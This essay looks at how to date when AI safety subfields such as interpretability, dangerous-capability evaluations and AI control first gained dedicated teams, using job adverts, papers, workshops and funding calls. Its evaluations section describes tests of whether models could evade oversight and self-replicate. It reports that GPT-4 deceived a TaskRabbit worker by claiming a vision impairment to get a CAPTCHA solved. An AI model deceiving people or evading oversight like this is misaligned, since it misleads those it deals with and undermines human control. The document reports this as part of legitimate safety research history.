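# Dating when a new AI safety subfield gained dedicated teams

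## What is being dated, and which records can date it

AI safety is the field of research that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, by accident or by pursuing goals their developers never intended. It has split into subfields, each with its own problem, methods and name. Three of the best known are mechanistic interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and AI control.

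Researchers in mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineer neural networks. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) describes them as looking for the specific algorithms and representations inside a model, rather than judging it from outside by its accuracy. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause grave harm if it, or somebody using it, tried to, for example by helping a novice make a pathogen or by breaking into a computer network. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may already be working against its developers and ask which safeguards would still hold.

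How long an AI safety subfield took to get full-time researchers depends on which events mark the start and end, though answers tend to come as a single round number. In May 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation that had just co-hosted a conference on control, announced in *ControlConf 2026* (2026) that "AI control is now a real field". By its account, a year earlier there had been scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and at Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models). That year doesn't measure the time to a first team, because it starts when teams already existed and ends when companies were putting control methods into use. A count of the time to a first team could start at the first paper, an earlier blog post, or the first model that anyone thought worth controlling. It could end at a job advert, the day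 a second researcher started work, or the day an employer put the team's name on its website.

The choice of reference dates can matter more than the quantity being measured. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, ran a program over the medical literature to find when research on the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir began to take off. The program gave July 2011, 29 months before US regulators approved the drug in December 2013. But Gracia had recorded four ways of fixing the reference dates, and the lead for the same drug and approval ranged from 7 to 29 months depending on the method. Gracia picked the case for its fame and has kept the program's specification secret, so the case is no evidence that the program works. It does show how much a lag can depend on the choice of dates.

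### Where the count starts

An opening event is the event from which somebody counts a lag. Four kinds are in common use, and they answer different questions.

A new capability can make a problem pressing. If a company releases a model that writes working attack code, the time from that release to the first team that tests for such skills measures how fast institutions reacted to the need. But capabilities improve gradually, so people looking back will often disagree about which model was the first to have the capability.

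The first statement of the idea usually appears in a talk, blog post or memo before any paper. It is the natural starting point for measuring how long it took to persuade employers and funders, but it is also the hardest to date, because an earlier statement can always turn up. Finding one moves the start date back and can only lengthen the measured lag.

A first paper has a date printed on it, but identifying which paper was first requires deciding what the subfield includes. Researchers who wrote older papers may never have thought of themselves as part of it.

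The first use of the name is the easiest to search for and probably the most misleading. Salatino's *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2018) describes an embryonic stage in which researchers from different areas already collaborate on a topic that has no agreed label. One example is the Semantic Web, a programme for making web pages readable by machines. Tim Berners-Lee and Mark Fischetti used the term in a 1999 book, but in Salatino's judgement the scientific community did not recognise it until a 2001 article in *Scientific American*. Labels can also be added to older articles. PubMed, the main database of medical research, uses official subject terms, and Gracia found one that indexers created in 2019 and then attached to articles from 2006. Another had 1,411 articles on its first day. Dating those topics by when the label was created would put them years too late, while using the oldest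 article carrying the label would put them years too early.

Keyword searches return more false matches when the search terms are ordinary words. When Gracia first searched for sofosbuvir, 26 of the 34 records returned were false matches, because the abbreviation SOF also stands for a fluid in which biologists culture embryos. "Control" and "evaluation" are far more common than "SOF". Engineers have published on control theory for generations, and a keyword search that does not exclude their work will date AI control to long before anyone proposed it.

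### What counts as a dedicated team

A dedicated team is two or more people who each spend more than half of their paid working time on the subfield. An employer or funder must have asked them to work on it together or given them a lead who is responsible for that work. Their posts must also be meant to outlast the current paper, which rules out a pair of summer interns. The team's date is the day the second person starts on those terms.

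A lone researcher who works on control all week is one full-time equivalent (FTE, the work of one person employed full time), but does not count as a dedicated team because there is no second person. This is the least comfortable of the exclusions, since the first full-time hire may well matter more to a subfield than the second. The second person is required for continuity, because a lone researcher's work stops when they resign. There is some precedent in *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015), which takes a "community of practice" to require both a number of people and a professional connection between them. The date a lone researcher started is still worth recording, under its own description.

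Five people who each give the subfield one day a week also add up to one FTE, and they don't meet the definition either, because each has a main job elsewhere and a manager there who can take the day back. Ten people on the same arrangement would still not meet it at 2 FTE, although two people working three days a week each do at only 1.2 FTE. Total FTEs are useful for measuring size but cannot replace the definition.

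A general safety team that writes one paper on the subject is harder to classify. It may have eight full-time members, a lead and a secure budget, but its mandate is safety in general, and only a few members worked on the paper, for a few months. It therefore does not count as a dedicated team. If two of those members then stay on the subject with their manager's agreement, they become a dedicated team at that point, quite possibly with no public record of the change.

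### Five records that can stand in for a team

That last case is so common that dating a team mostly requires working from markers. A marker is a datable public record taken as a sign that a subfield has reached some stage. The ramp-up lag is the time from the opening event to the first dedicated team, or to the marker used in its place.

The **first paper** appears after its authors decide that a piece of work is ready to show. A preprint can appear within days of that decision and the conference proceedings version comes months later, but the research started months before either. The first paper may come well before or after the first dedicated team. People in a general safety group, or students who aren't paid for the work, may write it years before anyone has a job in the subfield, while a company team may work for a year before it publishes anything. An analyst who has already used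 the first paper as the opening event cannot also use it to mark when a team formed, because the lag would always be zero.

**Job advert.** An employer writes a job advert after somebody has approved a salary, so this record is closer than the others to the decision that matters. The advert may go up within weeks of the approval, and the new person starts some months later. An advert for a founding post therefore comes before the team, while one for a post on an existing team comes after it, and often only the wording distinguishes them. Some posts stay empty, and some adverts list half a dozen research topics without committing the employer to any of them. An employer who moves existing staff onto a problem needs no advert at all. Employers also take adverts down once they have filled the post, so the surviving date may be that of a web archive's copy, which shows only that the advert was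 up by then.

A **named team** is a group that its employer publicly calls by the subfield's name, even if it has only one member. The employer may announce the team as soon as it forms or years later. The team may also be an existing group that was renamed, with the same people doing the same work. A group that does the subfield's work under a broader title leaves no such record. Statements by outsiders help a little. For example, FAR.AI's remark that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic had dedicated control teams "a year ago" shows that those teams existed by around the spring of 2025, but not when they began.

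**Workshop.** Researchers propose a workshop, and the conference's chairs accept or reject it. For NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) sets a proposal deadline of 6 June, with decisions on 11 July and workshops on 11 to 13 December. A workshop therefore takes place at least six months after its organisers decide to propose it and five months after the chairs accept it. The chairs ask whether a topic is important and fresh, and they want each proposal to answer "Why now?", so the first workshop on a topic is decent evidence that it has recently caught people's attention.

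A missing workshop is much weaker evidence, because a subfield can be active without one. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, and its chairs had to work with a limited number of rooms and balance research areas. None of the 102 titles contains the word "control", yet FAR.AI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, had drawn 200 people to their second annual control conference in April.

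Conference attendees can't be counted as staff either. In *London ControlConf 2025* (2025), FAR.AI wrote that many people were new to the field or had yet to engage with it directly, and that this earlier conference should help them catch up. Workshop organisers may also have other main jobs. NeurIPS allows up to eight organisers per proposal and does not ask how they spend their working week.

A **funding call** is a funder's public invitation to apply for grants that lists the subfield as a topic. It records a willingness to pay for such work. In early 2025, for example, the large philanthropic grantmaker Open Philanthropy issued *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months across 21 research areas, including control evaluations, a narrower topic than control as a whole. The call, which Narayanan (2025) forwarded to a university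 mailing list, invited applications even from people who had "barely thought about" the topics. It offered support ranging from credits for running commercial models to seed money for new organisations.

The call goes out after the funder's staff have chosen the topics and before any applicant has a grant. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff investigates a potential grant and writes up the case for it, with larger grants investigated in more depth. Seed money for an organisation, the kind of grant most likely to produce a dedicated team, is therefore likely to be among the slowest to follow the call. Other grants may produce no team and only pay for computing time for someone who already has a job. Listing a topic also takes little commitment when there are 20 others on the list. The call shows that a funder wanted people to work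 on control evaluations in 2025, but another record is needed to show whether anybody was doing so or started because of the call.

### Subtracting one uncertain date from another

The calculation is a subtraction:

lag = marker date − opening date

Epidemiologists have had to think carefully about such subtractions because they estimate delays during outbreaks from patchy records. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park et al., 2024) defines a delay as the time between a primary and a secondary event. Some delays, such as the incubation period, must be positive, because nobody shows symptoms of an infection before catching it. But the serial interval, the time from one patient's first symptoms to the first symptoms of a person they infected, can be negative, because the second patient may develop symptoms first.

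Most ramp-up lags can be negative. A company can hire people to work on an idea before anyone has published it, and well before anyone has settled on a name for it, though not before someone has had the idea. If two researchers start in January and the first paper appears in October, the lag from first paper to dedicated team is minus nine months. That figure is correct and means that the paper came out of the team. It also means that the first paper was a poor starting point for measuring how long the team took to form.

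Often neither date is exact. Write the date interval of the marker, meaning the earliest and latest dates on which it can have happened, as [a, b], and that of the opening event as [c, d]. The shortest possible lag pairs the earliest marker with the latest opening, and the longest pairs the latest marker with the earliest opening. The lag therefore lies within

[a − d, b − c]

In an invented example, the founder of a subfield called tripwire auditing first described it in a talk, which the surviving slides date to between 1 March and 1 June 2021. An employer's staff page listed no tripwire team on 1 January 2022 but listed one on 1 September 2022. The lag between the talk and the team was therefore at least 7 months (1 June 2021 to 1 January 2022) and at most 18 (1 March 2021 to 1 September 2022), so the records are consistent with both "about a year" and "a year and a half". The 11-month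 uncertainty in the lag is the sum of the uncertainties in the two dates, 3 months for the talk and 8 for the team, so dating the talk precisely helps little if the team's date remains vague. If the earlier copy of the staff page had dated from 1 April 2021, the possible lag would have ranged from −2 to 18 months, and we could not have told from the records whether the talk or the team came first.

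It is safer to report the whole interval than its midpoint. Charniga and colleagues warn that when such intervals are long, an event is not equally likely at every point within them, because the odds depend on the course of the epidemic. Hiring in a fast-growing field probably behaves similarly, with more teams starting late in a long interval than early in it, though nobody has the data to say by how much. Sometimes one end of the interval is missing. FAR.AI's remark about existing control teams gives b but not a, so it sets a longest possible lag without a shortest. For a subfield that still has no team, only the shortest possible lag is known.

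### First appearance and sustained growth

Everything so far dates a first paper or a first team. Whether the subfield then grew is a separate question, and scholars who study emerging research topics from publication records have argued for years about whether "emergence" means first appearance or growth. Rotolo and colleagues found that some dictionaries define emerging as coming into existence and others as becoming prominent. Their own definition of an emerging technology has five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence that persists over time, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity about how it will turn out. Only three of the 12 earlier definitions they compared mentioned growth. They add that growth can show up in the number of people involved, in funding or in publications, and these need not rise together.

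Rotolo and colleagues divide the attributes into three phases. In pre-emergence, novelty is high, growth is slow or has not begun, and the boundaries are blurred. During emergence, a community of practice may form and the counts rise sharply. In post-emergence, growth levels off or declines, and regular conferences and dedicated journals are signs of this phase. AI control fits this sequence badly, because it had an annual conference by the time FAR.AI was prepared to call it a real field, and nobody at that conference seems to have thought the field had stopped growing. The scheme's designers drew it up for technologies such as molecular biology, and may have assumed that conferences are harder to organise than they now are.

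Turning attributes into dates requires thresholds. Salatino separates a topic's "hard debut", the first paper to use its label as a keyword, from its "soft debut", the year in which it reaches five papers. In the database that Salatino used, deep learning made its hard debut in 2003 and its soft debut in 2005. The five-paper threshold is meant to screen out labels that one author tried and nobody else took up. Wang (2017), in *A Bibliometric Model for Identifying Emerging Research Topics*, keeps four attributes (novelty, growth, coherence and scientific impact) and gives each a numerical cut-off. Research on graphene, the one-atom-thick form of carbon, averaged 39 papers a year in the three years to 2005 and 203 in the three years to 2007, a ratio of 5.2. Graphene therefore counted as an emerging topic when the growth cut-off was 5, but not when it was 10.

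Early growth is also a poor predictor of later growth. Khanbayov and Kurban counted papers at five large AI conferences and wrote a rule to flag topics that were new, accelerating and spreading between conferences in 2022. Of the 71 topics they flagged, only 19 had at least tripled their yearly count by 2025. They also report an average of about two years between a topic's first appearance at scale and its surge, but they calculated it from five topics that did surge, such as diffusion models, so it can't be used to estimate how long the others would have needed.

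Their tables list 13 mechanistic interpretability papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The conferences themselves grew from 12,121 papers to 19,800 over the same period, so the subfield's share rose a little less than fivefold while its count rose nearly eightfold. That is sustained growth on either measure, and 2025 is a defensible date for it. But 2025 is too late a date for the first team, because people had already been working full-time on mechanistic interpretability for years.

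## Mechanistic interpretability and its two starting dates

Mechanistic interpretability has two defensible starting dates because two groups of researchers later came to work on language models, often with the same methods. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI concerned with text) were publishing analyses of what goes on inside neural networks by 2016. The name "mechanistic interpretability" dates from 2020 and comes from a group at OpenAI that was then studying image classifiers.

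### Two communities, one subject

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell both histories in *Mechanistic?*. Both had published in the older NLP community, so they belong to one of the two groups they describe.

In the early NLP studies, researchers mostly tried to find out what a network had learned about language, often by probing. The researcher feeds sentences to the network, records its internal activations, and trains a small classifier to predict, say, each word's part of speech from them. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it, and NLP researchers were soon debating whether it does. Interest grew with the spread of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational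 Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 ACL added an "Interpretability and Analysis" track to its main programme. This community had papers and a workshop before the name "mechanistic interpretability" existed.

Chris Olah came from computer vision, where "interpretability" mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a classifier's answer. Researchers increasingly doubted these maps, and Olah wanted to work out the algorithm from the network's weights instead. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom. The paper calls a set of such features, together with the weights that connect them, a circuit. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this kind of analysis from saliency maps.

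The name marked a real difference in vision research. In 2021 Olah and others, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the goals and methods of that work as a direct continuation of existing NLP research. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk that deeper understanding might reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some people in the wider alignment community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know about the newcomers, and when they found out, several complained publicly that people were reinventing their tools.

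### Four meanings and the start date each implies

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of the term. They don't give start dates for these, but one can infer rough dates from the research they cite.

In the *narrow technical* sense, the term covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe's example is the induction head. A language model that has read "ABABA" can predict "B" because some of its components search for an earlier "A" and others attend to whatever followed it. To show that a component does such a job, researchers have to interfere with it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the standard procedure, activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a clean input and stores its activations, runs it on a corrupted input that spoils the answer, then repeats the corrupted run with a few of the stored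 activations swapped in. If this restores the right answer, the components that produced those activations mattered. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit two papers from 2020 with first using the technique on neural networks, but they also cite a 2018 NLP study that used interventions to check its probes, which puts the start at about 2018, in NLP. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires the whole causal path from input to output, which would exclude most early work published under the name, including the work on induction heads.

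The *broad technical* sense covers any research that describes a model's internals. Such research had begun by 2016 for language models and earlier for image models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Olah's co-founder there, calls 2014 to 2020 the "early era" of mechanistic interpretability, although nobody used that name until years after the work began.

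In the *narrow cultural* sense, mechanistic interpretability is whatever the community that grew up around Olah's work produces, and it starts in March 2020 with OpenAI's first essay on circuits. The boundary is social. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in that community, counted activation patching as mechanistic but left out the paper he credited with the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe also sort papers by how the lead authors entered the field.

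The *broad cultural* sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. This research is as old as any work covered by the broad technical sense, but calling it "mechanistic interpretability" is recent. NLP researchers adopted the label after the newcomers had begun to publish at academic conferences and had brought students, grant money and attention with them.

For the history of an AI safety subfield, the narrow cultural sense fits best because it covers the people who took up the work largely out of worry about AI, although defining a field by its membership is awkward. A history of when people were first paid to look inside neural networks should start in 2016 or earlier and include university laboratories. In either case, the starting event and the later milestone should come from the same community. Counting from the NLP papers of 2016 to the first academic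 workshop with "mechanistic" in its title would suggest that researchers had to wait until 2024 for a workshop, when the NLP community had its own in 2018.

### How exact is the 2020 start?

*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 as the first essay in the Circuits thread, a series in the online journal Distill. In their closing notes, Olah and colleagues write that in 2018 Olah began trying to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons" from their weights, and that in 2019 he presented the essay's ideas in a keynote at VISxAI, a visualisation workshop. The first work therefore dates from 2018, the first known public statement from 2019 and the first paper from 2020.

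The date of the name is less precise. Saphra and Wiegreffe place its first public use in the Circuits thread, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021, and also say that Olah first described mechanistic interpretability in 2020. Together, these statements date the name to between 10 March and 31 December 2020. The phrase they quote from the first essay is "mechanistic implementations", not the name itself, so 10 March is best treated as the earliest possible date. Researchers at Anthropic gave the first explicit definition in December 2021, comparing the work to a programmer's reverse engineering of compiled software.

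### OpenAI's Clarity team and Anthropic's interpretability team

The earliest good candidate for a dedicated team is OpenAI's Clarity team, which Olah led. It existed by 1 November 2019, when *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) summarised his thinking on the AI Alignment Forum. In the comments, Olah mentions "other members of the Clarity team". Gabriel Goh, who writes of working "in Clarity at OpenAI", says the team is trying to reverse-engineer a fairly sophisticated vision model.

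Several people with the same employer, lead and problem come close to the definition of a dedicated team, but proof of how they divided their working week is missing. Olah and colleagues mention "thousands of hours" spent studying individual neurons by March 2020, though they don't say who put in the hours. A full-time year is roughly 2,000 hours, so the figure is about what one would expect if two or more people had made this their main job. The team's start date is harder to establish than its existence. Olah began in 2018, Goh extended the work, and Nick Cammarata then took it up, so the second person arrived sometime between 2018 and 1 November 2019.

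Nobody could infer the subfield from the name "Clarity", so the group does not count as a named team, and anybody who searched for one in 2019 would have missed it. The group's size is also hard to determine from author lists. *Zoom In* has six authors, all at OpenAI, but two of them appear in the contribution notes only for building infrastructure. The editors of Distill list nine participants in the whole thread, but it was an open collaboration run through a Slack channel, so an outsider can't tell employees from volunteers.

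Anthropic's team cannot be older than the company, which Amodei, Olah and others founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Amodei writes that the founders made interpretability central to the company's direction and developed the basic mathematics and software for studying language models in the same year. The first papers in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* date from December 2021. The team probably formed well before then, because the first batch included a long theoretical paper, a set of exercises and two pieces of research software.

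The public name came later, at least on that site, where "Anthropic Interpretability Team" appears with an update from May 2023. By late July 2023, Olah was advertising jobs on the team. The team had been publishing since 2021, so dating its formation from either record would put it much too late.

### The funding call of 2021

Open Philanthropy's first call to list interpretability came out while Anthropic's researchers were presumably finishing those first papers. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), posted on 28 October 2021, is the forum version of a request for proposals on aligning deep learning systems. It lists four research directions: interpretability, measuring and forecasting risks, techniques for enhancing human feedback, and truthful and honest AI. One direction in four is a firmer commitment than one topic in 21, which is what control evaluations got in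 the 2025 call. The heading was "Interpretability", without "mechanistic", and the original call may be slightly older than the forum version.

The grants are much harder to date than the call. Open Philanthropy reports a total of $15,700,072 across all directions but gives no award dates. It last updated the amount in March 2024, so the awards fall somewhere between the autumn of 2021 and that month. It names 23 recipients and lists five of them under interpretability, each at a different university: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse. It doesn't break down the money by direction or say how many people it paid for. The call can't explain OpenAI's team, which already existed in 2019, or Anthropic's, which almost certainly existed by October 2021, so any dedicated teams it produced were in universities.

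### The workshops

The first academic workshop under the name "mechanistic interpretability" took place in July 2024 at ICML, a large machine learning conference. One of the organisers announced it as a "lagging indicator" of the subfield's legitimacy as an academic field. That seems right, and the community's publishing habits explain a good part of the lag. People who post their results on forums have little use for a conference workshop, and before 2023 few of these researchers submitted to conferences at all. The qualifier "academic" matters because an invitation-only workshop had taken place at MIT in 2023.

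The organisers welcomed any work that brought people closer to a principled understanding of model internals, even if it wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. The workshop took its name from Olah's community but accepted work under something like the broad technical sense of the term, so its size is a poor measure of the narrower group. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third edition at ICML 2026, reports that over 600 people attended the second, at NeurIPS 2025. Six hundred is three times the turnout at the 2026 control conference, although a workshop inside NeurIPS can draw on thousands of people already there.

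### Why the paper counts differ

Paper counts can date a subfield's growth once someone has decided which papers belong to it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, an index of journals and conference proceedings, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024.

They describe two ways such a search can go wrong. "Exclusion" means missing relevant papers, either because their authors don't use the name or because the work is on a blog that no database indexes. "Broadness" is the opposite error of including irrelevant ones. Most of their PubMed results concerned medicine, including a study that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain cancer. Even after they added "machine learning" to the search, Web of Science returned isolated works from as early as 2010, a decade before Olah coined the term. Small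 changes of wording also matter, as a search for "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning" found only five publications from 2024. Their figures don't quite match, since they report 24 papers in total for the phrase on 17 April 2025, but the yearly counts add up to 35.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models instead of a search phrase. The models read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, picked out those on AI safety, and assigned each a topic. The resulting shares imply about 417 papers on interpretability in 2025, including perhaps a few on monitoring, which Silva and Oduro put in the same group. Khanbayov and Kurban report 100 for the same year.

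The fourfold gap comes mostly from the rules for counting papers, since the numbers of papers searched were similar. Silva and Oduro covered 20,160 papers from 2025, and Khanbayov and Kurban covered 19,800, with four conferences in common. Khanbayov and Kurban's program extracted keywords from titles and authors' own keyword lists, then merged variants into standard labels, so a paper generally had to carry the label to count. Silva and Oduro's rule includes any paper that yields general insight into how models represent or reason, even if it studies a toy model and never uses the word "mechanistic". Their rule is close to the broad technical sense of the term, whereas counts of the label reflect who has adopted it. Those counts also rise when an NLP researcher renames an existing line of work, and they don't distinguish renamed research from new research.

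None of these counts is useful for dating the start. Silva and Oduro included only papers from the conferences' main tracks. This leaves out *Zoom In* and the reports that Anthropic published on its own site, so the subfield's founding documents are missing from the years that matter most.

### A falling share of a growing field

Silva and Oduro also report that interpretability fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. On its own that looks like decline. But the number of papers is the share multiplied by the total, and the total rose from 34 to 1,282:

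2020: 0.559 × 34 ≈ 19 papers

2025: 0.325 × 1,282 ≈ 417 papers

Interpretability papers therefore increased about 22-fold. All other safety papers increased 58-fold, from 15 to about 865, as researchers turned to attacking chat models, training them to behave and building safeguards around them. Interpretability's share of safety papers fell because the rest of the field grew faster, but its share of all papers at the ten conferences rose from roughly 0.3% to 2.1%.

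The 2020 percentage is also sensitive to classification, because moving two of that year's 34 safety papers into or out of the interpretability group would shift it by six percentage points. The 2025 figure doesn't have this problem, but both depend on how Silva and Oduro define safety. They put robustness and explanation for narrower models in a separate class, and a broader definition would change the denominator in every year.

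### The dates side by side

In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date. The first paper has one row covering both of its possible roles. The last two rows give dates for the teams themselves, for comparison with the markers.

| Role | Event | Date | Precision | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening event | NLP researchers publish analyses of neural models' insides | By 2016 | Year | Later history by Saphra and Wiegreffe |
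| Opening event | Olah starts to work out neurons' mechanisms from their weights | 2018 | Year | Participants' own notes, in Olah and colleagues |
| Opening event | Olah presents the ideas in a keynote | 2019 | Year | Participants' own notes |
| Opening event | First public use of the name | 10 March to 31 December 2020 | Interval | Later history |
| Opening event or marker | First paper, *Zoom In* | 10 March 2020 | Day | Publication date |
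| Marker: funding call | Open Philanthropy lists interpretability | 28 October 2021 | Day, for the forum version | Post on behalf of the funder, by abergal |
| Marker: named team | "Anthropic Interpretability Team" | By May 2023 | Latest date only | Employer's research site, Anthropic |
| Marker: job advert | Jobs on Anthropic's existing team | By late July 2023 | Latest date only | Team lead's public post |
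| Marker: workshop (NLP community) | First BlackboxNLP | 2018 | Year | Later history |
| Marker: workshop (under the name) | First academic workshop, at ICML | July 2024 | Month | Organisers' announcement |
| Dedicated team | OpenAI's Clarity team | 2018 to 1 November 2019 | Interval | Staff comments under the post by evhub, and participants' notes |
| Dedicated team | Anthropic's interpretability team | 2021, by December | Interval within one year | Founder's recollection, in Amodei, and dates of first papers |

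## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the first evaluation teams

Researchers have always tested the models they train, so the start of this subfield depends on which tests count. If any benchmark counts, it began no later than 2009, when computer vision researchers released ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. If the subfield includes only tests of whether a model could cause severe harm, the earliest clear public evidence of it is a job advert from July 2022.

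### Which tests count

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the narrower definition. Existing tests measured properties such as racial bias, toxicity and the tendency to recite copyrighted text. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to add tests for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption. Alongside dangerous-capability evaluations, they included alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to do such harm. Their nine dangerous capabilities include breaking into computer systems, helping to build weapons, deceiving people and self-proliferation, in which a model escapes the system it runs on, earns money and rents computers to run other AI systems. They left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, even though a model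 might well need them for the dangerous capabilities.

A finished dangerous-capability evaluation can look much like an ordinary benchmark. Beth Barnes, who led the first team, explained the difference in an interview with Filan (2024), *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. She starts from a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen, and works out what an AI system would have to do in it, such as rent servers from criminals while a government tries to stop it. Nobody can run that as a test, so evaluators replace it with a task they can code, repeat and score, and then with shorter, cheaper tasks that stand in for the hard parts. They may end up with programming problems that could have come from any benchmark. These problems count as a dangerous-capability evaluation because of the reasoning behind them, which a keyword search won't detect.

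Many people use a middle definition. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) groups capability and alignment tests as "safety evaluations" and counts nine company papers on them. By that definition, the subfield dates back to at least 20 November 2021, when Barnes posted a proposal for measuring the alignment of current models. Its first funding call would be Open Philanthropy's October 2021 request, which covered measuring and forecasting risks.

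### The team at the Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, in April 2021. By the summer of 2022, Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, was running an evaluations project there. In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, posted on 19 July 2022, Barnes (2022) asked for 3 to 10 contractors to join "my existing team of 3-4 contractors/interns". The contractors would play the environment in a text-based game where a model tried to make money and copy itself, and would judge the model's moves. The pay was $50 an hour for at least 20 hours a week, and Barnes thought two months of work was likely and an indefinite arrangement plausible. The post shows that people were working on evaluations, but not that this was the main job of two of them.

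A second advert, *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev*, published on 9 September, is much stronger evidence. It described "a new team" that Barnes mostly ran, reporting to Christiano. Two long-term contractors, Mihnea Maftei and Brian Goodrich, worked on it full time. The group had a lead, a shared mandate and two people besides Barnes, so it meets the definition of a dedicated team unless contractors don't count. The earliest possible date is less firm, but METR, as the group is now called, describes 2023 as its "first full year of operation", which implies that it started during 2022. The team therefore formed between January and 9 September 2022.

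Neither advert shows when anyone started work. ARC offered the September posts on a three-month trial while still unsure of its longer-term hiring plans, and it replaced both job descriptions in December. The July advert is also an awkward starting point for measuring the lag between the idea and the first staff. It is the earliest clear public description of the project, and Barnes already mentions a team in it, so any period when the idea existed without staff left no public record.

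### Founding date, first hire and first result

The evaluations team started after ARC was founded and before METR became a separate organisation, so neither organisation's founding date is the right one for the team. On 19 September 2023 the group, by then known as ARC Evals, announced that it planned to leave ARC, and on 4 December it announced that it was becoming a separate nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). By then Barnes's team had tested models from two companies. A team incubated inside a nonprofit can use its host's legal status and administration, so its own founding date will usually come well after its first hire.

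The first public result falls between the two. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) dates ARC's write-up of its tests on GPT-4 and Claude to 17 March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4. Evaluators who test an unreleased model can hardly publish before its developer is ready, so the date depended as much on OpenAI's schedule as on ARC's. A fuller technical report followed on 1 August.

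Barnes writes in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* that the evaluations tested whether the models could gain resources on their own and evade human oversight. She explains in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, that her team gave a model a task, such as using a credit card to set up a server running a copy of itself, and watched where it failed. If they thought a better tool would have got it past the obstacle, they supplied one and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to use the web, so a person acted as its browser and followed its commands. Staff sometimes chose the best of several actions it proposed, or corrected its mistakes, because they could not yet fine-tune it (train it further on examples) and did not want to underestimate its abilities.

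The models could do several of the component tasks but could not reliably combine them. GPT-4 got a worker from the site TaskRabbit to help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, after claiming to have a vision impairment. It could describe a phishing campaign in detail but would send the victim a link before building the website.

METR now also studies whether AI agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Its current staff list is therefore a poor guide to how many people evaluate dangerous capabilities.

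### A founding paper that came after the team

Later researchers tend to trace the subfield to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which appeared in May 2023. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, credits Shevlane and colleagues with proposing the framework and then lists the tests that others ran. A reader relying on such citations would conclude that the framework came before the testing. Citation years can also mislead. *ANCHOR*, for example, gives 2024 for the report that ARC Evals released in August 2023.

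Evaluation work began before the paper was published. Shevlane and colleagues write that early work is "already underway" and cite ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Christiano is one of the 21 authors, and they thank Barnes for comments. They also mention projects at Google DeepMind, including one led by Mary Phuong in which a model had to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. Evaluation work at Google DeepMind later spread across several teams. The paper provided a framework for work that people were already paid to do, so the lag from this paper to the first team is negative.

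Their acknowledgements also mention the best candidate for a first workshop, a one-day event on dangerous-capability evaluations that Steven Adler, Anne le Roux and Jade Leung organised in February 2023. The note omits the venue, programme and attendance, and whether outsiders could apply. There is also no clear counterpart to the 2024 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability. February 2023 is best read as the date by which a workshop had taken place.

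### What the other teams announced

Apollo Research, based in London, published the fullest staffing record. It announced itself on its own site on 29 May (Apollo Research, 2023) and posted a longer version on a forum the next day, naming its starting team of eight. One of the eight would not join for a few months, another was chief operating officer, and a third had left, according to a later edit. Apollo planned to divide its work between interpretability and behavioural tests of deception, but didn't specify who would do which. Two people probably spent most of their time on the tests, but the post doesn't prove it.

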